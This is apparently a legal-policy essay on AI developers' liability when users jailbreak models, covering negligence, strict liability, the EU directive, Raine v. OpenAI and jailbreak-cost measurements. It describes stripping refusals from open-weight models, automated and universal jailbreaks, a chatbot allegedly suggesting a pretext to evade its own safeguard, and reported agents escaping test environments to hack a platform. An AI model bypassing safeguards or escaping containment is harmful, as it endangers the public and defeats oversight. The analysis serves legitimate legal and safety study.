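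Weil also claims that a developer cannot be found negligent for releasing a dangerous model when no known precaution would have made it safe. This seems legally wrong. Ramakrishnan quotes Lord Reid's remark in the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. But few models will be that harmful. For the rest, a jury would have to weigh all of a model's benefits to users against all the harm criminals might do with it, and strict liability avoids that comparison.

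Existing doctrine is a considerable obstacle to strict liability. Courts apply strict liability to the person who sets off dynamite but have generally refused to apply it to the seller. They are also reluctant to call a common activity abnormally dangerous, and releasing very capable models is becoming more common. Ramakrishnan adds that the boundary is hard to draw. A court might call a model's ability to attack a power grid by itself abnormally dangerous, but it would then have to decide whether the ability to find flaws in complicated code, or in simple code, also qualifies. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) accept that courts will need different rules for different AI harms.

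A legislature could impose strict liability by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The paper says that developers of the most powerful AI can't be relied on to take reasonable care.

Henson takes her model from nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor operator buys insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount. After a serious enough accident, the operators give up their defences, so victims only have to prove their loss and its cause. The Act also caps the operators' liability. Liability under an AI version would be easier to insure than unlimited strict liability, but somebody else would bear any loss above the cap.

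Henson does not want strict liability for every AI injury. Her main example, a hospital tool that favoured White patients over Black patients when choosing who needed extra care, does not involve misuse. Nuclear operators also don't sell anonymous members of the public access to their reactors, so the nuclear comparison is weaker for jailbreaks than for accidents.

### Subsidies and refusals

Weil proposes subsidies to address the problem of lost benefits. If AI development does good that developers aren't paid for, governments can reward it with grants, tax credits or prizes and still make developers pay for the harm.

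Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy for AI development does not affect the decision to answer a particular request. As an example with invented figures, suppose programmers often ask for code that attackers can also use. One request in 10,000 leads to an attack that does $50,000 of harm, so the expected harm is $5 per answer. Each answer is worth $20 to the public, but the developer earns only $1 from it. A strictly liable developer loses $4 per answer on average and will refuse, although answering does four times as much good as harm. A court applying a negligence standard to the same figures would find that answering was reasonable.

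A billion-dollar grant would not change the developer's decision, because the developer would receive it whether the model answered or refused. A payment of more than $4 for each answer would change it, but officials would have to know which kinds of answer deserved the payment. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature will create such a scheme, or that anyone could run it well.

His argument depends on the developer earning very little from the answer. If programmers would pay $6 for it, the developer could charge them for the risk and strict liability would do no damage. Some professionals probably would pay, but when a programmer repairs a security flaw, much of the benefit goes to people who never bought the answer. Negligence liability also causes some excessive refusals, because courts make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. Ramakrishnan accepts this and suggests that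 judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

### Harm too large to pay for

Neither rule works well when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures.

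| Safety measures | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to the public | Cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The public is best off with the comprehensive measures, but a strictly liable developer that cared only about money would stop at the basic ones, because it can't lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives it a reason to do more, since a careful developer may owe nothing. His figures support this only if a court would accept the advanced measures as reasonable. The developer would then choose them, because they cost $10 million less than the basic measures plus the risk of bankruptcy. If the court insisted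 on the comprehensive measures, the developer would choose the basic ones and accept the risk of bankruptcy, because it wouldn't spend $200 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

Weil's framework, as Harvard College (2026) summarised it for a talk, would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities and use punitive damages to address risks too large to insure. If a jailbroken model helped someone poison a family, for example, the damages might also reflect the risk that the same weakness would help someone poison a city. Weil concedes that companies might then focus on eliminating the small incidents that serve as warnings and do little to prevent a catastrophe. He would therefore allow these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk.

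### The European directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires compensation without proof of fault, but the injured person must still prove that the product was defective. After a correction in May 2026, it applies to products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, though a substantial modification may bring them under the new one. No court has yet applied the new rules to a jailbreak.

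The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) count AI systems as software, and therefore as products, and treat the companies that provide them as manufacturers. So a European developer can't make the argument that OpenAI is making in Florida. But the recitals don't count "information", such as the contents of an e-book, as a product. If a model attacks a computer, the software clearly causes the damage, but if it only gives instructions that a criminal follows, the developer can argue that the information caused it.

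A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including the design, the reasonably foreseeable use and any cybersecurity requirements. The existence of a better rival product is not enough to prove a defect. Because the test is what people are entitled to expect, a developer can't lower the standard just by pointing out that the public has become used to bad safeguards. A court could easily find jailbreaks foreseeable, since developers and users know that people attempt them, but it is less clear how much resistance to them people are entitled to expect.

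A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence that it has to disclose, or if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. These rules resemble Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine and, like it, leave it unclear whether a jailbreak is a malfunction.

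Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act also caused the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability, which is close to a jailbreak. If a criminal jailbreaks a defective model and shuts down a hospital, a patient injured by the shutdown can recover in full from the developer, which may then try to recover the money from the criminal. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, so someone who jailbreaks a model and gets hurt may receive little or nothing.

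Article 13 helps only a claimant who has proved a defect and shown that it caused the damage. If the model was as safe as people were entitled to expect, the developer owes nothing. The developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. A developer could say that the particular jailbreak technique was unknown, and the claimant would answer that the general weakness was well known. The directive doesn't settle whether the defect is the general weakness or the model's vulnerability to that particular technique.

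The rules on when a product must be safe favour the claimant if the developer hosts the model. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary safety update can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe at launch. A developer that learns of a jailbreak and leaves it open for months would have a weak defence.

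Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data they don't use professionally. The hospital could not claim, and neither could a European in the position of the Mexican taxpayer, because stolen records and purely financial losses don't qualify. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. A university's open-weight model would often be exempt if its licence was open enough, but it is uncertain whether the exemption covers a company that gives a model away to attract customers for its paid services. Someone who removes a model's refusals and then markets the altered version can become its manufacturer.

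### A reason not to look for weaknesses

Ramakrishnan warns that liability of any kind gives companies a reason not to investigate their own products. If a test report shows a classifier failing, plaintiffs can use it as evidence that the developer knew about the failure, which can lead to punitive damages. The report can also help prove that the model caused the harm. Drug and car makers have the same incentive not to investigate, but regulators make them test and report. AI developers face much less regulatory pressure, although they know more about their models than anyone else.

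Replacing negligence with strict liability would not remove the problem. Proof that the developer knew of a weakness would still tend to increase the damages, and proof that its model caused an attack would cost it more, because it would have to pay even if it had been careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company choosing between a hosted model and an open-weight one. The hosted model's logs may help victims trace an attack to it, while a downloaded copy leaves none. Either rule therefore rewards the open-weight release, which is riskier, but under negligence a jury can also count that choice against the developer.

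*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) offers a more hopeful view, using case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that thorough documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers. The Raines' lawsuit over their son's death supports both positions. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI answers that the model passed thorough testing and cites its published scorecard, a defense it could not have made without running tests.

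The warning is probably less serious for jailbreaks than for a slow poison that only the manufacturer can study. Outsiders look for jailbreaks and publish them whether or not the developer does, and a developer that never looked would seem careless to most juries. The more realistic danger is that the developer makes only a shallow search. A company can hire testers for a week when it needs them for three months, or tell them not to write down what they find, and a jury may never learn what a longer search would have uncovered. The European disclosure rule doesn't solve this, because a company only has to hand over evidence it has.

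Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injured someone and failed to look for the harm or hire independent evaluators. That would make ignorance more expensive, but he doubts it would be enough, and wants government or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone gets hurt.

### The safeguards each rule would demand

Negligence sets no maximum attack success rate. It usually requires about the same classifier as the risk-utility test does, but it also covers what the developer did before and after release. A developer whose classifier was excellent at launch could be negligent if it then ignored a report of a universal jailbreak for a month. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed an unusual weakness might owe nothing. An open-weight developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a negligence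 case would mostly be about what it tested and whether it should have released the model at all.

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm a jailbreak causes, however robust its safeguards were. The developer in the earlier invented example would still buy the first classifier and reject the second, because it would weigh the same costs against the same harm. Strict liability would therefore lead to the same safeguards as a duty of reasonable care, as long as the developer could afford to pay its victims. But the developer would also pay for the remaining $8 million of harm each year. If the model earned less than that after its other costs, the developer would have to charge more, restrict who could use it or withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model could only stop offering new copies, and would keep paying for any crimes that victims traced to the old ones.

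## Whether the user's bypass relieves the developer

In most of the examples so far, a criminal used the developer's model to hurt people. The developer may have tested its classifier carelessly, but the attacker chose to jailbreak the model and attack the hospital. The developer will argue that this choice caused the injuries, and the patients will answer that the classifier was there to stop people like the attacker. Long before chatbot lawsuits, courts faced much the same dispute over factory machines, and their rulings varied by state.

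### Stolen chemicals in Buffalo

A superseding cause is a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of responsibility. American courts once treated almost any deliberate crime as a superseding cause. Under the narrower rule in Section 449 of the Second Restatement of Torts, a crime does not relieve the defendant if the chance that someone would commit it is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless.

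New York's highest court applied this reasoning in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers who worked at a high school stole chemicals from its laboratory and left them in bushes, where an eight-year-old boy found them and was badly burned. The school authorities were liable even though the theft was deliberate, because the reason for locking up dangerous chemicals is that children may take them.

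A classifier that blocks requests for ransomware exists to stop people who want it. If the developer carelessly built a bad classifier, the attacker's criminal intent is a weak excuse. The European directive on product liability reaches a similar result for defective products.

The difficulty of the jailbreak still matters. If the Buffalo teenagers had needed explosives to open a steel vault, the school would probably have escaped liability, but mainly because it would have stored its chemicals carefully. Similarly, a developer whose safeguards withstand a specialist for months will usually win by showing that it took reasonable care, without having to argue that the specialist's persistence broke the chain of causation.

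That argument is more useful when the harm has little to do with the safeguard. If a user gets past a classifier for biological weapons and then has the model forge a will, the developer's carelessness about weapons is not a reason to make it pay the heirs.

### A hole in the safety gate

A similar dispute arises in product liability, where Section 402A, the American Law Institute's original strict liability rule, covers a product only if it reaches the user without substantial change. Manufacturers therefore have a defence of substantial modification when somebody makes a safe product dangerous by altering it.

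The leading New York case is *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). Robinson was 17 when a plastic-moulding machine caught his hand. The machine had a safety gate and could not run while the gate was open, but his employer had cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a cord. Robinson argued, with some evidence, that the manufacturer knew or should have known this customer would cut the hole.

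A jury found the manufacturer partly responsible, but the state's highest court dismissed the claim. It held that a manufacturer need not design a product that is "impossible to abuse or one whose safety features may not be circumvented". The manufacturer is not liable when a customer destroys the usefulness of a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been". The court feared that any other rule would make manufacturers liable for every injury involving their products. Developers make a similar point about jailbreaks, and this precedent would be very helpful to them in court.

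Later New York decisions limited the rule. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the court let a worker sue over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a jury could find that the maker had purposely designed it to work without the guard. A developer that lets business customers switch off a classifier would face a similar argument. In *Hoover v. New Holland* (2014), a teenager lost an arm to a farm machine after its owner had removed a worn-out plastic shield. The court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because the jury could find that the shield was too flimsy for ordinary use. A plaintiff could compare that shield to refusal training that fails in a long but ordinary conversation.

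*Liriano v. Hobart* (1998) allowed a different claim. Liriano, also 17, lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer, a supermarket, had removed the guard. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard. Hobart, the manufacturer, later learned that many customers were removing guards and began putting warnings on new machines. The court held that a manufacturer may have to warn about a foreseeable modification even when it isn't liable for the design. Adding a warning label is cheap, while designing a machine that nobody can tamper with is nearly impossible.

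A duty to warn about modifications does little for the victim of a jailbreak, because a criminal will ignore the warning. The duty makes more sense between businesses. For example, a company that builds a customer-service bot on an open-weight model would benefit from knowing that its own retraining may weaken the model's refusals.

In California, where many of the AI suits are, the standard jury instruction on misuse and modification relieves a manufacturer only if the misuse or modification was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. Few jailbreaks would meet that test. Developers employ people to look for jailbreaks and forbid them in their terms of use, which is good evidence that they expect users to try. A plaintiff who defeats this defence must still prove a defect or carelessness.

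### What a prompt leaves unchanged

The comparison with machine guards is weaker for a hosted model than it looks. Robinson's employer physically changed the machine by cutting into its gate, but a user who jailbreaks a hosted model leaves the classifier running and the model's parameters unchanged. The user exploits a weakness that was already there, so a court could decide that nobody has modified the product and treat the case as misuse.

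*Robinson* also concerned what happens after a product leaves the manufacturer's possession. Reed-Prentice could not repair a gate in somebody else's factory, but a developer can still repair a model it hosts. The hole in the gate also endangered one company's workers, while a jailbreak posted online may work for thousands of people.

Robinson could also claim workers' compensation even if his lawsuit failed, and his employer had at least some reason to keep its machines safe. A patient hurt by an anonymous hacker has neither protection. But the *Robinson* court protected a manufacturer that arguably knew about one crude and repeated alteration. A developer can fairly say that its position is harder, because it faces people who deliberately look for weaknesses it doesn't know about.

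A court that followed *Robinson* closely might protect the developer whenever a user circumvents a safety feature, because the opinion uses the word "circumvent". The developer of a filter that fails at the second attempt would then get the same protection as the developer of one that takes a specialist three months to defeat. *Hoover* suggests that New York's judges would not go that far.

### Raine v. OpenAI

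*Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) is the best-known case in which a developer blames a user for getting past its safeguards, and the person harmed was the user himself. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued that August over GPT-4o, the model behind his version of ChatGPT.

According to the complaint, ChatGPT at first resisted a dangerous question and offered crisis resources, but answered after Adam gave an innocent reason for asking. His parents allege that ChatGPT had earlier suggested that kind of reason to him, in a reply that also acknowledged he might be asking for himself. If so, ChatGPT itself showed him how to get past its safeguard, and the company can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

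The parents allege that the model reached Adam unaltered and that he used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. The safer design they point to is one they say OpenAI already used for copyright. According to Bloomberg Government, they claim the company blocked users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no safeguard ever ended a conversation.

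The parents also rely on test results that OpenAI published with a later model. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. They infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with single questions before release. The results suggest this but don't prove it. The gap matters to the argument about bypass because a user who presses on after a refusal is having a conversation of several rounds, which single-question tests don't cover.

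In its November 2025 answer, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Under the California instruction, OpenAI can escape liability altogether only if the use was unforeseeable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, the company says that ChatGPT pointed Adam to support resources more than 100 times, that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings, and that he broke the terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

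OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quotes selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts will be key evidence of whether Adam was evading a safeguard or doing what the product invited him to do.

OpenAI can also argue that Adam's suicide was a superseding cause, which would relieve the company of liability. American courts have traditionally treated suicide this way, with exceptions, for instance when the defendant was responsible for looking after the person, as a hospital is for its patients. Even if Adam's conduct does not relieve the company, a jury could reduce the damages by whatever share of the fault it assigned to him, though jurors may be reluctant to assign much to a 16-year-old in a crisis.

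No reported ruling has decided whether Adam's alleged bypass relieves OpenAI of responsibility. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy paused the coordinated California cases until a trial judge took over. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that there were about two dozen cases by July 2026 and that plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more. Swift expects the litigation to last for years.

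### Other suits over failed safeguards

In most of the other suits, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT should have refused or raised an alarm and did neither. They don't describe a jailbreak. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, announced three more such cases in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

A smaller group of plaintiffs was hurt by what a user did with the model. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a woman whose former boyfriend allegedly used GPT-4o to write fake clinical reports calling her abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She argues that he could not have produced such convincing documents so quickly without it. In the suit over an alleged poisoning plot, Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports the claim that ChatGPT fed the wife's delusions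 about her husband before writing her a "personalized plan". If so, the model helped create her intention as well as carry it out, and it would be harder for OpenAI to call her an outside force.

One set of conversations has led to both kinds of claim. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns her death, and a federal case brought for his estate concerns his (Daily Journal, 2026). OpenAI can ask a jury to assign fault to Soelberg in both cases. Because Adams did nothing wrong, only the federal case could involve a reduction in compensation for the plaintiff's side's own conduct.

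State governments have brought a different type of claim. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, alleging that the company knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, according to Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026). The Florida Attorney General's Office describes the case as one about deceptive practices. In such a case, as in Virginia and Oregon's suits over Grok, whether a particular user got around a filter matters much less.

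Two suits from November 2026 differ because no malicious user was involved. California sued OpenAI on 16 November after reports that its models had independently carried out cyberattacks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC*, four nonprofit groups are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They cite hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke out of their test environments in July and hacked another company's platform, and they ask for an injunction under California's unfair competition law. The companies may have other defences, but they can't argue that a jailbreaker broke the chain of causation. A victory for the plaintiffs in either suit would therefore do very little to clarify what developers owe when somebody jailbreaks a model.

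### Dividing the fault

A court can hold both the user and the developer responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes criminal offences for people who knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, together with strict liability for developers when the public is harmed. Civil juries can divide fault between the parties by percentage.

The rule for collecting damages matters more than how the jury divides fault. Suppose a patient suffers a $1 million injury, and a jury assigns 80% of the fault to an untraceable hacker and 20% to the developer. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the patient gets $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which may then try to recover $800,000 from the hacker.

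American states differ on whether a careless party must also pay a deliberate wrongdoer's share of the damages. Under the Third Restatement's rule, which fits jailbreaks well, someone who negligently fails to protect a person from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. Otherwise, the careless party would pay less the worse the criminal behaved. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1997, in a case about a shooting in a shop's car park, but the legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023.

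Nobody yet knows how real juries will divide fault in AI cases, but one experiment gives some idea. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (November 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues recruited 199 American adults online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, in which a voice-cloning scam, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or deleted business data had cost someone $100,000. They divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that made and ran the AI system, and the system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and could revise those percentages.

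About 36% of the participants whose answers passed the checks blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they could no longer blame the system, they often shifted its share to someone other than the company. The victim's or the user's share rose in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system. Part of this increase is expected, because removing one party raises the others' percentages, but in 26 of the answers the victim or the user gained more than a proportional increase would explain. One participant had assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the system. When the system was no longer an option, the participant lowered the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%.

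Money had much less influence. Some legal rules have a threshold, where a small change in the percentage of fault can leave the victim with nothing or make one defendant liable for all the damages. Among the answers given under such a rule, only 10 of 258 moved across its threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint and several liability on careless AI companies and users, because jurors would seldom invent fault to make a rich defendant pay. The experiment supports this only weakly, since the results for one of the rules are compatible with an effect of almost 15 percentage points.

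None of the four cases involved a jailbreak or a user who meant to cause harm. The participants all had degrees and, unlike jurors, did not discuss the cases with one another. They usually assigned at least as much fault to a party that had both a duty and the ability to prevent the harm as to one that had only one of these or neither. Under the theory of blame behind the experiment, people who cause harm on purpose receive more blame than any of these parties. If that holds, jurors will put most of the fault on the jailbreaker, who usually can't pay, and the victim's compensation will depend on whether the state uses joint and several liability.

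The weight-loss case may encourage OpenAI, because participants put an average of 64% of the fault on the victim, who had ignored a written warning to see a doctor. That was well above the 50% the researchers had intended. But a jury would see Adam Raine very differently, because the weight-loss victim was an adult who knew about his kidney disease, and a doctor had testified that the AI system's diet was safe.

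### Safeguards that users can remove

*Robinson* fits open-weight models much better than hosted ones. Someone who downloads a model and trains away its refusals has altered the product after it left the developer's control and destroyed a key safety feature. In New York, that alteration could defeat a claim about the model's design even if the developer knew it would happen.

Safety training has been cheap to remove from published models for years. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which Meta had published, for less than $200. Afterwards the model refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two standard tests and performed about as well as before on ordinary tasks. In 2024 Volkov did the same to a model of similar size from the next generation in 30 minutes on a single processor. Both removals took less effort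 than the employer's bypass in *Robinson*.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive hostile retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues published one in 2024 that withstood thousands of steps of it in their tests. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the attack could defeat it and another safeguard of the same kind. They warned that it is very easy to overestimate such a safeguard's durability, because its designers can test only the attacks they think of.

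Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out information related to biological weapons, and their models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. However, the models were small and could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The approach is also less promising for cyberattacks, since repairing insecure code requires understanding what makes it insecure.

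These results affect the legal argument in opposite ways. If no durable safeguard exists, a plaintiff cannot name a feasible alternative design and has to challenge the decision to release the model. If filtering the data works at low cost, a developer that relied on refusal training alone could have done better. The plaintiff could then argue that the defect was already in the model when it left the developer, and that the user who removed the refusals only exposed it.

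More than one company may also have altered the model before it caused harm. Mukherjee and Chang propose mapping each contribution in order to divide responsibility among the original developer, those who retrain the model, the businesses that offer it to the public and the users. That would help when a company strips out the refusals and sells the result, but less so when whoever removed them is anonymous and the original developer is the only one left to sue.

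### Pistols that convert easily

Gun law is a close comparison because legislators have had to decide how easily a product may be turned into something more dangerous. A small illegal device that costs around $20 can make some Glock pistols fire automatically. Chicago sued Glock in 2024. The city said that its police had recovered more than 1,100 converted Glocks in two years, and that the company had long known about the problem and could have changed the design. New Jersey and Minnesota filed similar suits that December.

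Glock can reply that the criminal who attaches the device has committed a serious crime and made a different weapon. Under *Robinson* that would be a strong defence. The cities and states argue instead that a company can be at fault for continuing to sell a design once it knows how often and how easily people convert it. They must also overcome the federal statute that protects gunmakers, which defeated Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson.

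In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed a California law that bars dealers from selling certain pistols from July 2026 if someone can convert them into machine guns "by hand or with common household tools". In 1982, the federal firearms agency had similarly classified some semi-automatic pistols as machine guns because a simple modification could make them fire automatically.

These rules are based on how much skill and effort it takes to convert a pistol. They don't require a pistol that nobody can convert, which would be impossible because a skilled machinist can convert almost anything. A legislature could write the same kind of rule for AI, for example by forbidding the release of a model if someone could restore certain dangerous abilities for less than $10,000. A developer could comply with such a rule, but not with a ban on jailbreakable models, and the dispute would be about the dollar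 figure.

The comparison has limits. Pistols that are harder to convert have been on sale for decades, so a ban on the easy ones leaves buyers with plenty of choice. But any open-weight model that relies on refusal training would fail a household-tools test today. Automatic fire is also illegal for nearly all civilians, while a model that refuses less has many lawful uses. A rule on removable refusals would make more sense if it covered only abilities that very few people can lawfully use, such as helping to make a biological weapon.

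### Whether the release is the fault

If a developer knows that anyone can remove a model's refusal training for the price of a cheap phone, it has little reason to count that training as protection against criminals. A careful developer would judge the release as if the model had no refusals at all. If that model would be too dangerous to give to everyone, publishing it is the careless act, and the developer should have expected a user to strip out the refusals. Under the reasoning in *Kush*, that user would not be a superseding cause.

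A New York court might still reject the claim, because *Robinson* applies to negligence as well as strict liability. The plaintiff would have to argue that the model had the dangerous ability from the start, so removing the refusals did not create the danger. That seems accurate. The machine in *Robinson* was reasonably safe as sold, and its manufacturer could expect most customers to leave the gate alone. An open-weight developer can likewise expect most users to leave the refusals in place. But a single user can remove them and publish the altered copy, which others can then use without removing anything themselves.

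The court would also have to weigh the public benefits of publishing a model's weights. Researchers can study an open-weight model in ways that a hosted service doesn't allow, hospitals can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and small businesses don't have to depend on a few suppliers. A developer could keep some of these benefits by hosting a model first and publishing it after seeing how people misused it. A jury could reasonably ask why a company that published a very capable model hadn't hosted it first.

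For most models released so far, a claim against the developer would probably fail. If equally capable models are already available to download, a criminal can use one of them instead, so publishing another adds little danger, even if its refusals are easy to remove. The first developer to publish a model with a new and dangerous ability does not have this defense.

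## How easily jailbreaks succeed and what stronger safeguards cost

A patient who blames a weak classifier has to show that a better one was available. The developer will answer that a better one would have cost too much or wouldn't have stopped the attack. Both arguments depend on measurements. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well the leading models resist jailbreaks and found very large differences between companies.

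### From 2023 to the first strong classifiers

In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, which described a way to generate jailbreaks automatically. They developed the jailbreaks on open-weight models and then tried them on commercial ones. The results already differed widely between companies. GPT-3.5 answered about 88% of the harmful requests, Google's PaLM 2 66%, GPT-4 54% and Claude 2 only 2%.

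In early 2025, Anthropic reported on a stronger defence in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran 10,000 AI-written jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without classifiers screening the requests and answers. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype had withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but it blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then let the public attack the later version for a week. Four people got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

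Anthropic began using such classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent that July. Courts assess a design as of the time of sale, so a developer can defend a 2023 model, but not a 2026 one, by saying that nobody was using a strong classifier when it was released.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

The most useful comparison is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI. The researchers tested the leading models of four companies in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester designed another 500 by hand.

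The team tested these jailbreaks on harmful requests in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. Running every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so the team began with eight requests in each domain. A jailbreak that worked on at least half of them advanced to a second set of 24, and one that worked on at least half of those advanced to the full set of 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

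| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert designs | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each domain |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 in each domain |

More than three-quarters of the expert's designs were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any particular model. About one in 16 random combinations also worked, so experience helped a great deal, but an attacker could succeed against Grok 4.5 without it.

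The dollar figures cover the developer's charges for using the model. They assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, tests each jailbreak on a few requests, and quickly drops the bad ones. An attacker who tested every jailbreak thoroughly would spend about $6,200 to find one for cyberattacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, instead of $581. Timm and colleagues found that varying their assumptions changed the costs but not the ranking of the models. An expert witness could therefore defend the ranking much more easily than the claim that a jailbreak costs exactly $58.

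Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more in each of the other four domains. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none in any domain.

### What the minimum cost means

For a model on which it found no universal jailbreak, the team could only estimate a minimum cost. It used the statistical rule of thumb that if 1,000 random trials produce no successes, the true success rate is, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 1,000. An attacker picking from the same pool would then have to test more than 300 jailbreaks on average to find a universal one, which the team estimated would cost more than $14,200.

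That figure depends partly on how long FAR.AI searched. If the team had tested 10,000 combinations and found nothing, the minimum would have been about ten times higher with the same safeguards. Random search also found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they have the same $14,200 minimum there as Fable 5, and the figure can't show which of the three is safest.

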